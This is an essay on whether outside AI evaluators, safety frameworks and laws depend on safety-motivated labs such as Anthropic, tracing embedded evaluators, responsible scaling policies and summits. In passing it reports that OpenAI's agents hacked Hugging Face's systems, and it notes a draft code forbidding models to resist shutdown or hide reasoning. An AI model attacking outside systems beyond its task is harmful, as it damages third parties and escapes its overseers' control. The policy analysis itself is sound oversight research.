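A defender of building frontier AI can object that compelled access still depends on the industry, because legislators pass such laws only when the industry lets them. A fair amount of evidence supports this. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy opposition from technology companies. The following year he signed SB 53, which had no audit requirement and which Anthropic endorsed. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that New York was also considering yearly audits, but the law it eventually adopted doesn't require them. In Washington, Trump has resisted new safety rules and settled for the accord.

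The best evidence that law can replace voluntary cooperation comes from Illinois. The audit requirement in its AI safety bill was "contentious among some industry groups", according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*. The bill still passed by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (Airia, *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework*, 2026). The public seems to agree with the legislators. In a 2026 Quinnipiac poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. In Europe, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice but is still subject to the AI Act.

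The industry can evidently weaken these laws, but it cannot veto them everywhere. Illinois's vote margins are weaker evidence of this than they look, because complaints from some trade groups are much milder than united opposition from the largest developers, and the audit leaves those developers considerable control. A law that let regulators choose the auditor or block a release would be a harder test. The objection would also help the case for careful builders only if such laws could not pass without their support. If legislators needed only some developers to stay neutral, companies with no particular interest in safety could do that too, perhaps because they prefer one predictable rule to a new demand after every incident.

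## Dependence on safety-motivated labs in particular

Companies with no special interest in safety can give outside evaluators access, and some legislatures have begun to require this. But those companies may cooperate only because a more careful company did so first. Whether outside bodies need a careful lab depends partly on which companies count as careful.

### Which companies count

Whether a frontier developer counts as safety-motivated depends on what it voluntarily gives up to reduce risk, because outsiders can learn that more easily than what its managers want. Anthropic is the usual example. In November, Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead over competitors, to act in line with its mission.

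OpenAI and Google DeepMind are harder to classify. OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and DeepMind's founders worried about the dangers of advanced AI well before Google bought the company in 2014. Judged by their founding aims, both count as safety-motivated. The evidence from conduct is less consistent. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. But after the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, as Cotra notes. Berkowitz (2026) also reports, in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, that Altman told Fortune on 11 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

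OpenAI delayed a share sale that might have broken records, which looks like a real cost, while Anthropic was going ahead with its own. On this one measure, OpenAI was the more safety-motivated company that month. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is probably genuine, but observes that it hasn't led him to postpone Anthropic's sale.

A sceptic could answer that a company whose agents had just attacked another company had good reasons to put off a share sale anyway. Outsiders can often see what a company gives up, but not what it expects in return. This problem is worse if Amodei is right that responsible practices attract good recruits, because a company may then adopt some of those practices simply to hire well. It therefore becomes harder to tell a safety-motivated lab from a commercial one as the race to the top succeeds.

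Meta and Microsoft did not begin with safety aims, but Meta gave METR access to its most capable internal model in early 2026, and Microsoft has drafted safety rules for its own models. Neither step seems to have required much sacrifice, so neither company qualifies as safety-motivated unless a few weeks of staff time count as a real sacrifice.

The definition of a safety-motivated lab also has to account for a careful team inside an ordinary company. Suppose ten researchers at such a company persuade their managers to host an evaluator. The evaluator may get everything it would get from a safety-motivated lab. But the team can't hold back a profitable model if the managers refuse, so the company meets the definition only if the team also wins some arguments when caution would cost the company money. Google DeepMind is arguably a very large team of this kind. If such teams can give evaluators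 what they need, careful people who want to help evaluators still have a reason to work at a frontier developer, but less reason to found one.

The table shows how much the answer changes with the definition.

| What makes a lab safety-motivated | Who qualifies | Who remains without them | How much evaluators seem to need such labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its founders' aims | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, most Chinese developers | A lot, since most of METR's partners would be gone |
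| The costs it accepts | Anthropic; OpenAI and Google DeepMind at times | Varies from year to year | Somewhere in between |
| Being more careful than every rival | Probably Anthropic alone | OpenAI, Google and all the others | Not much for access, which OpenAI and Google also give; less clear for norms |

The first definition best supports a defender's claim that evaluators depend heavily on safety-motivated labs. But by that definition, such labs were at the frontier before Anthropic existed, and Anthropic only added another. The definition by costs is still the most useful, as long as it describes a company's conduct over some period rather than its permanent character. By that standard, Anthropic is the clearest case of a safety-motivated lab, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are borderline, and Meta and Microsoft are ordinary developers.

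### How a careful lab might move its rivals

An evaluator with an untested method needs a company to host the first trial. A company that would host evaluators if all its competitors did may refuse to be the only one whose flaws are published. A safety-motivated lab might go first anyway. METR's first small embedded exercise took place at Anthropic in March 2026, and OpenAI hosted a similar one seven months later. However, a company without good motives could also be the first host.

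A careful lab can also show that a practice is affordable. Amodei says the race to the top means proving by example that responsible practices are possible. A company that hosts evaluators and still sells one of the best models gives its rivals less excuse for refusing, and no nonprofit can set that example. An ordinary company would be more convincing than a careful lab, because a company that cared only about profit would soon drop a practice that lost money. When a lab known for making sacrifices hosts evaluators, rivals can dismiss this as another sacrifice.

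Rivals also have to learn how to carry out a practice. Cotra, who works at METR, says that companies mostly learn about each other's work from what they publish, since sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. She often talks to company researchers who read other companies' risk reports to see how they handle problems such as monitoring, but the reports are rarely detailed enough to be as useful as they could be. Outside investigators could supply some of the missing detail by publishing more of what they find, but some company would still have to develop the practice first.

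The most specific mechanism Amodei describes is recruitment. He says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, X. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become "much more interested in X". He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

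Outside bodies would find it hard to reproduce this mechanism. A researcher who turns down OpenAI to join METR may send a similar message, but METR hires far fewer people than Anthropic and takes no customers away from OpenAI. If the mechanism is as strong as Amodei believes, it is a good reason to have a careful company that competes for the same staff.

But the evidence for it is thin. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and he names no practice that spread this way. A company that becomes interested in X may adopt it, or may only prepare a better answer for the next candidate who asks. Even without Anthropic, candidates could put pressure on companies, for example by choosing Google DeepMind over OpenAI because of X. And careful researchers who join Anthropic can't argue for X from inside OpenAI or Google.

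In a footnote, Amodei says that the race to the top also works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, though not "quite as powerfully". He doesn't estimate how fast the effect weakens as a company falls behind, which probably depends on the mechanism. An evaluator can learn to work inside a company of any rank. Recruitment probably depends more on rank, since many researchers want to work on the best models. A lab that mainly wanted to help evaluators might therefore be able to do so from third place, while one that relied on recruitment would have more reason to race.

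A developer can also vouch for a proposal to lawmakers. If a trade group says that a rule is unworkable, a company that already follows the rule can contradict it. Amodei's November essay outlines a law based on five principles:

1. requirements to assess risk
2. testing and auditing
3. embedded evaluators
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI by itself
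5. pacing of the frontier as a whole

He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following all this voluntarily, as a demonstration that it believes in the principles.

A respected lab can also make weak rules look sufficient. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

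For an outside body that wants a strong law, a modest proposal from Anthropic could be worse than silence, because legislators may treat the careful company's proposal as the most that any reasonable person would ask for. Karpf argues that Amodei has only ever called for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making rivals adopt tests it already runs. Anthropic could reply that the purpose of a race to the top is to get rivals to match its practices, and that a modest bill that passes does more good than a strict one that fails. Lawmakers can also hear from other companies. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER AI Act, which includes licensed assessors, in September.

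### The spread of embedded evaluators

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September 2026. According to Berkowitz's timeline, the heads of three rival developers endorsed it within nine hours. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026) reported Nadella's support by that Monday. The table compares what each executive said with what his company then did.

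| Company | What its leader said | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Dario Amodei) | 10 a.m.: it was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team such access |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI (Elon Musk) | About 11 a.m.: "Dario is right" | Signed the White House accord |
| OpenAI (Sam Altman) | 12.30 p.m.: agreed on the need for pacing; also promised to follow Anthropic on embedded evaluators | Signed the accord; named four evaluators, with narrower access, on 16 November |
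| Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) | 7 p.m.: "the direction is correct", though the details needed work | Google signed the accord |
| Microsoft (Satya Nadella) | By 14 September: backed AI evaluators | Published a draft code of conduct for its own models |

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter cited all five statements as calls to embed outside evaluators. That reads too much into the statements by Musk and Hassabis, who endorsed the essay but did not commit their companies to anything specific. Altman was more definite, calling embedding a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would do it too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

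Anthropic acted faster than OpenAI and gave more. It announced METR's access 33 days after the pledge. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) summed up the terms by saying the company could not silence its evaluators. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's agents, about becoming an evaluator. OpenAI took 65 days to name its evaluators. One critic told NPR that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

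The order of events suggests that Anthropic led. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all referred to Amodei by name, and Mowshowitz describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's. Anthropic had also been moving in this direction for some time. For a 2025 review of one of its risk reports, it gave METR some unredacted internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees.

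Amodei probably made it safer for the others to say what they were already inclined to say. A new round of recruitment doesn't explain Altman's reply that day, because he replied within two and a half hours, which left candidates no time to turn down OpenAI and explain why. Years of such conversations might still have made him more receptive.

They had many reasons to be inclined that way. Amodei attributed his own change of mind to faster AI progress since the summer and the Hugging Face hack. The hack could have influenced Altman independently, especially since OpenAI's agents were responsible. An Anthropic researcher had also just resigned with a dire public warning. The midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were asking the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. If several companies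 were responding to the same events, the first to react could appear to have led the others.

Altman's decision on the share sale supports this reading, because he announced it to Fortune the day before Amodei's essay appeared. Evaluators had also been asking for deeper access before any chief executive offered it. On 28 July, METR set out what outsiders would need to investigate an incident. METR and Redwood Research then worked inside OpenAI, and on 26 August, more than two weeks before Anthropic's pledge, they published their findings on the Hugging Face hack. At the end of September, Apollo Research wrote that it had spent the previous couple of months preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

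In November, OpenAI presented its programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise, as Mowshowitz points out. This seems to credit the government rather than Anthropic, but few companies like to credit a competitor. The accord also came 17 days after Amodei's essay and recommended similar steps, so Anthropic may have influenced OpenAI through the White House.

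The terms of OpenAI's programme are better evidence of why it acted than its choice of whom to credit. The accord asked only for an independent auditor or evaluator, but OpenAI invited several organisations to work on site and offered them access to things like source code and training data, depending on the project. Government pressure therefore doesn't fully explain the programme. Nor does Anthropic's example, because OpenAI has not yet copied the most demanding part of the pledge, access like an employee's.

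Without Anthropic's pledge, OpenAI would probably still have given some evaluators access over the following year, since it had already done so in August. It is much less likely that Altman would have promised them employee-like access. His promise has been useful to outsiders even though OpenAI hasn't kept it, because critics can now judge the company by it.

Starting a programme earlier can also be valuable. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have started the same programme six months later, and evaluators would then have begun with much more capable models and less experience.

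### Access before the pledges

Anthropic's earlier record is less impressive. In the first half of 2023, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. As of spring 2024, METR seemed to have had no special access to any model since then. Google DeepMind was reportedly the only developer that had recently given an outside evaluator early access to test for dangerous abilities, and the access was minimal. The UK's institute apparently tested two Gemini models, but only versions with safety training, and it could not train them further. Anthropic already had its responsible scaling policy, but the policy mentioned outside audits only among its early thoughts about more dangerous models.

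A dated list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows a similar gap. After GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, the next entry is OpenAI's GPT-4o in August 2024, which METR tested after OpenAI had released the text version. From then until late September 2026, METR lists eleven evaluations in partnership with a company. Seven covered only OpenAI's models, three only Anthropic's, and one both. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but there could still have been long gaps between those tests.

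METR could apparently have done this kind of testing without Anthropic. It would have struggled if neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had been involved, because none of the eleven involved any other company. Someone who counts OpenAI as a safety-motivated lab can therefore cite the same list as evidence that METR needs such labs.

Anthropic has offered some explanation for the gap, saying that working with METR had taken a lot of scientific and engineering support. One of its staff later argued that no outside organisation could yet carry out a proper audit. Someone at METR agreed that it was short of capacity, but thought that companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle and that Anthropic could do substantially more. The gap shows that having a safety-motivated lab at the frontier was not enough to get evaluators access, though it doesn't prove that they can do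 without one.

### Norms from other developers

On 14 September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code would forbid them to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that a model would have to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Amodei's pledge probably didn't prompt the draft, which Microsoft published only two days after his essay.

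A defender of Anthropic could reply that Microsoft had older examples to follow, including the constitution Anthropic had published for Claude. The draft has also required little of Microsoft so far, because the company has not yet used it in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide its development of models from 2027. An ordinary developer can evidently write a safety norm, but Microsoft has not yet shown that it will follow one when doing so loses money.

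Google DeepMind has also taken the lead in proposing an industry body. In September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reports that a July essay by Hassabis prompted these talks, which began before September's alarm. Hassabis had suggested a US-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. If the body is created, Anthropic will have been one of several participants, and Google DeepMind, a borderline safety-motivated lab inside an ordinary company, will deserve the credit for starting it.

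### How to tell a needed lab from a helpful one

Anthropic was present throughout the events of 2026, so those events can't directly show what would have happened without it. It would be more informative if Anthropic retreated, for example by ending METR's access, while public alarm and government pressure stayed about the same. If OpenAI then kept its evaluators with no law requiring it to, the practice would no longer depend on Anthropic, whoever had started it. If OpenAI's evaluation programme shrank soon afterwards, that would be strong evidence that the practice had depended on Anthropic.

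A calmer period could also provide evidence. If Anthropic adopted a burdensome new practice without a recent incident or pending law to prompt it, and its rivals did the same within months, Anthropic's example would be the most likely cause. The closest case so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report. Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in early 2026, before the summer's incidents but after Anthropic had shared internal documents with METR. That fits the race to the top, but METR organised the exercise and all four companies took part in the same round, so METR's persuasion may explain their participation equally well.

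More specifically, if the recruitment theory is right and companies copy a practice because they are losing candidates over it, the practice should spread first among companies that hire from the same pool, and more slowly to others, such as most Chinese developers. If it spreads equally fast to both groups, the cause is probably something else, perhaps pressure from customers or a public scare. Anthropic could help test this by naming a few of the practices Amodei calls X and giving the dates when it and its rivals adopted them. Former recruiters at those rivals could then say whether they remember candidates mentioning those practices.

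OpenAI may provide some evidence early in 2027, when Apollo Research's pilot should end and Transluce hopes to return with broader access. If OpenAI moves closer to employee-like access without a new incident or law prompting it, Anthropic's standard will look more influential than it does now. If OpenAI offers only what the accord asks for, it will be hard to argue that evaluators there needed Anthropic's example to get their access.

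## What each claimed counterexample shows

Evaluators have not worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic long enough to show whether the practice would outlast Anthropic's support. Responsible scaling policies are a better test because they are three years old, a dozen companies have published one, and Anthropic has withdrawn part of its own.

They are also the critics' best-known example of a norm from outside the industry. An example counts against the claim that norm-setting requires safety-motivated labs only if the outside body changed what developers do and that change would probably have happened without those labs. Several of the usual examples meet only one of these conditions.

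### Who invented responsible scaling policies

In its 8 March 2023 essay on why it needed frontier models, Anthropic wrote that it would soon make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. It published a policy of this kind on 19 September. METR, then called ARC Evals and part of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, published its own proposal a week later, so both Anthropic documents came out first.

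Anthropic nevertheless gives METR the credit. When it announced the policy, Anthropic recognised ARC Evals' "leadership in originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired its approach. Amodei said the same at the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park that autumn, according to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. A company that wants a reputation for leadership has little reason to credit someone else falsely, so these statements are good evidence of METR's influence. But METR was also working out its ideas in early 2023, and the public documents don't show whether Anthropic had heard them before its March announcement or had arrived at a similar plan alone.

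METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked each company to say which dangerous abilities its current safeguards couldn't handle, how it would test for those abilities, and what protections they would require. It also asked whether the company would pause if the protections weren't ready, and how outsiders could tell that it had kept its word. One of METR's examples was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. Its developer would need security and safeguards good enough to stop anyone from stealing the model or using it to get that kind of help.

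A company couldn't adopt this outline as it stood. Anthropic turned it into a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels biologists use for handling dangerous organisms. Amodei has said that he devised the series himself and spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, while one of his co-founders spent half of theirs.

The inventors were also not fully separate from Anthropic. METR thanked Christiano for much of the intellectual content and Karnofsky for help with the framing and language. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) says that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025. A commenter under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* pointed out that Christiano was one of the first trustees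 of the panel to which Anthropic's board ultimately answers.

These ties weaken METR as an example of an outsider, but they do little to show that the invention depended on Anthropic. If Anthropic had never existed, Christiano and Karnofsky would still have worried about AI. METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as Claude, so it would still have known what the models of the time could do. Others had similar ideas. OpenAI (2023) describes a board it ran jointly with Microsoft, which had to approve any model release above a certain capability level and had already reviewed GPT-4.

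The best opposing argument is that METR wrote for a particular audience. It called these policies "a first step safety-concerned labs could take themselves" and said it had not designed them for policymakers. If no such labs had existed, METR might have written something quite different, perhaps a model law. But it probably would still have proposed tying safeguards to tested abilities.

### The first adopters

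Anthropic's policy was the first, but only by three months. The table gives the order of events.

| Date | Event | Months after Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first policy | 0 |
| 26 September 2023 | METR publishes its proposal | Less than 1 |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI says it is developing a Preparedness Framework | 1 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the framework | 3 |
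| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | 8 |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise frameworks at the Seoul summit | 8 |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes its framework | 17 |
| March 2025 | METR counts twelve published policies | 18 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause alone | 29 |

OpenAI knew about Anthropic's policy and METR's proposal. It explained that it wasn't using their name because a model's abilities can jump without an increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces Preparedness Framework to track and mitigate AI risks* contrasted the framework with the policy of OpenAI's chief rival. That fits a race to the top. But OpenAI had its earlier board to build on, and the British government had asked it for a policy. Without Anthropic, it would probably have published something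 similar, though perhaps later or in vaguer terms.

The answer changes if one removes OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well. The first three developers to publish were those whose founders had set out with safety in mind. Meta had the same opportunity and didn't take it. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), ministers asked several leading companies before the Bletchley summit for their policies in nine areas, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling". Seven companies answered. On that item, Meta (2023) cited its record of responsible development and the voluntary commitments it had made at the White House in July, but named no ability that would make it hold a model back.

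Some developer had to be the first to adopt one of these policies, so first adoption clearly depended on a developer's cooperation. If founders' aims determine whether a lab is safety-motivated, first adoption probably also depended on safety-motivated labs. If only Anthropic counts as safety-motivated, that dependence looks weak, because OpenAI followed soon after. Judging labs by the sacrifices they accept gives no clear answer, since a company gives up little on the day it publishes such a policy.

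### How the policies spread

By the spring of 2024, Google DeepMind could draw the idea from several sources. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* cites four for its approach: the British government's paper on good practice, METR's proposal, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's. It also thanks METR for its expertise. Without Anthropic, three of the four would remain. The timing suggests that the Seoul summit was a further influence. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced the framework in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* four days before the summit opened its list of signatories, and a forum post from that week, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, hoped that the company had rushed it out for the occasion.

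At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They included Samsung, IBM, the South Korean internet company Naver and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and say how it would keep risks below them. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. These terms are very close to what METR had proposed eight months earlier.

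Meta also signed the Seoul commitments, and the timing of its framework suggests that the deadline they set influenced Meta more than competition did. In the eight months between Anthropic's policy and Seoul, Meta had Anthropic's example and a direct question from the British government, but it published no such policy. It then signed a promise with a deadline and published its framework around that deadline, 17 months after Anthropic's. Meta (2025) said the framework was in line with its Seoul commitment, but this wording is weaker evidence than the timing because companies credit summits rather freely. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025), for example, lists OpenAI's framework as progress on the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul, although OpenAI had published it five months before Seoul.

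The Seoul commitments were only partly successful. By late 2025, four more companies had signed, and twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that hadn't, including France's Mistral and all three Chinese signatories. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published something narrower. If companies adopted these policies mainly to avoid losing recruits to Anthropic, those that compete with it for staff should have adopted them first. The early adopters and the Chinese companies fit that prediction, but Naver and Abu Dhabi's G42 published frameworks even though they presumably lose few candidates to Anthropic.

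More companies have also written safety policies than have put them into practice. METR found in December 2025 that nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the eight, so ordinary developers will promise in writing to halt under certain conditions. But The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, had found that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, failed to meet every part of what they promised at Seoul.

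A defender of building frontier AI can reply that ministers would have had much less success if no company had already written a policy. Karnofsky has similarly observed that, in the current political climate, regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. The early adopters did contribute by setting an example, though any developer could have set it.

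METR was also reaching governments without relying on Anthropic's policy. In its September 2023 proposal, METR said it had been consulting several parties and cited statements about responsible scaling by a California state senator and by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary. Those statements came no more than a week after Anthropic's policy, so the politicians can't have been waiting to see how it worked. The Seoul commitments would probably still have happened in some form without Anthropic, but without any of the three early adopters, they might have been no more specific than the White House commitments.

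### Whether the policies last

A company can publish a policy without changing what it does. The best evidence that any of these policies made a difference comes from Karnofsky, who helped promote the idea and then spent more than a year trying to make it work. He believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something very like the policy. This took work from many teams with other priorities, including those that ran the products and dealt with annoyed customers. The policy made jailbreak resistance a declared company goal and gave one officer the job of coordinating the teams.

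He is less enthusiastic about the rest. The policy led Anthropic to put more effort into protecting its models from theft, but he worries that this drew attention away from duller security work that mattered as much. He isn't even sure that the jailbreak work was worth all the effort. An employee has reasons to praise his company's policy, but these doubts make his account of the one success more believable.

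Anthropic's promise to pause did not last. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in answer to a 2023 request from the British government, called the commitment to pause or delay models perhaps the policy's most notable feature. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a third version that dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally. This version separates what the whole industry should do from the company's own plans, and requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

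Karnofsky led the revision and gives several reasons for it. He never expected a company to stop while others carried on, and METR's original proposal had an escape clause for that situation. The clause allowed a company to continue if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them, as long as it told its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's policy had always allowed for changes if competitors made no similar promises. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a firm promise, and says Anthropic is responsible for that.

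His argument about evidence is stronger. The people who designed the policies imagined that it would be obvious when a model crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards because it could no longer show that its models added little to the risk from biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a good deal of research, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused with such uncertain evidence would persuade nobody and would seem to be raising a false alarm. The promise was also distorting the company's judgement. Declaring a model over the next threshold would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, so there was enormous pressure to find that it was still under. He felt that pressure himself, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

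That is a serious problem with self-imposed rules and a reason to have someone else decide whether a model has crossed the line. A company could also use the same reasoning to drop any promise that was about to cost it money. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* took the less charitable view that companies were weakening their commitments as the profits at stake grew. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to keep unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

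A retreat by Anthropic can show whether a norm depends on the company, but this one is hard to interpret because the norm was already weakening elsewhere. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) had reported that some companies' commitments had grown weaker without clear justification. Some companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let all of them relax together. While Anthropic's promise lasted, it had not kept its rivals' promises firm. By 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a robust commitment against releasing AI that it judged highly dangerous.

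The duty to publish a framework is more secure because the law now supports it, so Anthropic's competitors would still have to publish if Anthropic closed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that these frameworks served as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules. METR's comparison of the texts shows the resemblance. California requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities, and the EU's code asks for measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the company's model hasn't reached.

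Someone also has to revise the policies as people learn from them, and this does seem to need a developer. Karnofsky had assumed in 2023 that companies would object to goals they couldn't reach. He learned otherwise by watching Anthropic try to prepare for attacks by foreign governments. He thinks it could not have been ready to withstand them in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. An outsider with only the published policy would have struggled to see this. Staff at an ordinary developer could have learned the same lesson, but only if their company had made a serious attempt and fallen short.

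### Government institutes

The British government influenced companies' policies in October 2023 and again at Seoul, both times through ministers and diplomacy. It made the first request before its testing institute began building its team that November. The summits are therefore good evidence that a government can set a norm, but they provide little evidence about whether testing models can do the same.

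The UK institute can test open-weight models without a developer's help, but it needs a company's agreement to test a closed model before release or without its safeguards. Under the Seoul commitments, companies should consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by governments, "as appropriate", which leaves each company to decide what is appropriate. Both Google and Anthropic have given the institute access, so without Anthropic it would still have access from at least one company.

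It is harder to say whether the institute has changed what developers do. Its tests of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 describe what the models can do, but not whether their developers did anything differently afterwards. Tests before release may have more effect, because a company can still fix a problem that testers find. But the company may never tell the public who found it.

The institute also has influence through its funding. METR lists it as a funder, and earns a small part of its income from advising the EU's AI Office. Government money is therefore part of the reason METR can refuse money from AI companies.

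The American institute, CAISI, has a similar record. It evaluated DeepSeek's models and disputed the company's claims about them, but it did not set a rule that DeepSeek had agreed to follow. An institute can inform people who set norms, such as legislators or large customers, without setting any itself.

### Public ratings

Raters need even less from developers than the institutes do, because many of them work from published documents. Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They took their standard from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, so they could define good practice without an AI company's example.

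Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so every company could have scored much higher without new ideas. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks hedged important actions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider".

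Without Anthropic, this exercise would still have eleven frameworks to rate, and the median would probably hardly change, but it would lose some of its best examples. Anthropic scored 75% on having a senior executive responsible for risk, and no other company scored above 25%. Raters could still ask for such an officer, because banks have them, but they couldn't point to a frontier developer that already had one. A safety-motivated lab is therefore useful to raters but not necessary.

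Stelling and colleagues suggest several ways ratings might change companies' conduct. A high score for one company shows the others that a practice is feasible. A low score might embarrass a company in front of recruits or regulators, and staff can use a detailed score to see what to fix. These are reasonable hopes, and research they cite suggests that companies often respond to public evaluation. But their study measures what companies had written at one point in time, so it can't show that any company improved because of a score. Other groups, including AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute, had already been rating these companies, and some commitments weakened anyway.

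The study could eventually provide better evidence. It contains 780 scores, each with a suggestion for improvement. If companies later adopt these suggestions more often than other changes of similar difficulty, the ratings probably had some effect.

When ratings are based on documents, a company can also raise its score by promising something it doesn't intend to do, and lower it by admitting that it won't. If Karnofsky is right that no frontier company would ever have paused alone, Anthropic became more honest in February 2026, and a rater who gave marks for written promises would have had to lower Anthropic's score. Karnofsky wants outsiders to compare companies' actual risk reports and goals as well as their written policies, and he expects such comparisons to push rivals to do better as long as the public is worried enough about AI. On his account, Anthropic partly relies on raters to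 spread its new policy, so the dependence is mutual.

### Expert reports and standards

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments agreed to support what became the International AI Safety Report. The report, led by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on the abilities and risks of advanced AI. Such a review doesn't need a company's consent, but it depends on published research, much of which needs capable models.

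The review's effect on companies is doubtful. The interim version came out in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. By then three developers had published policies containing the summit's main idea, so that idea can hardly have come from the review. The review may have affected companies indirectly, by persuading some governments to take the subject seriously. Bengio didn't expect persuasion to be enough. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* quotes him welcoming the companies' promises and saying that regulation would be needed too.

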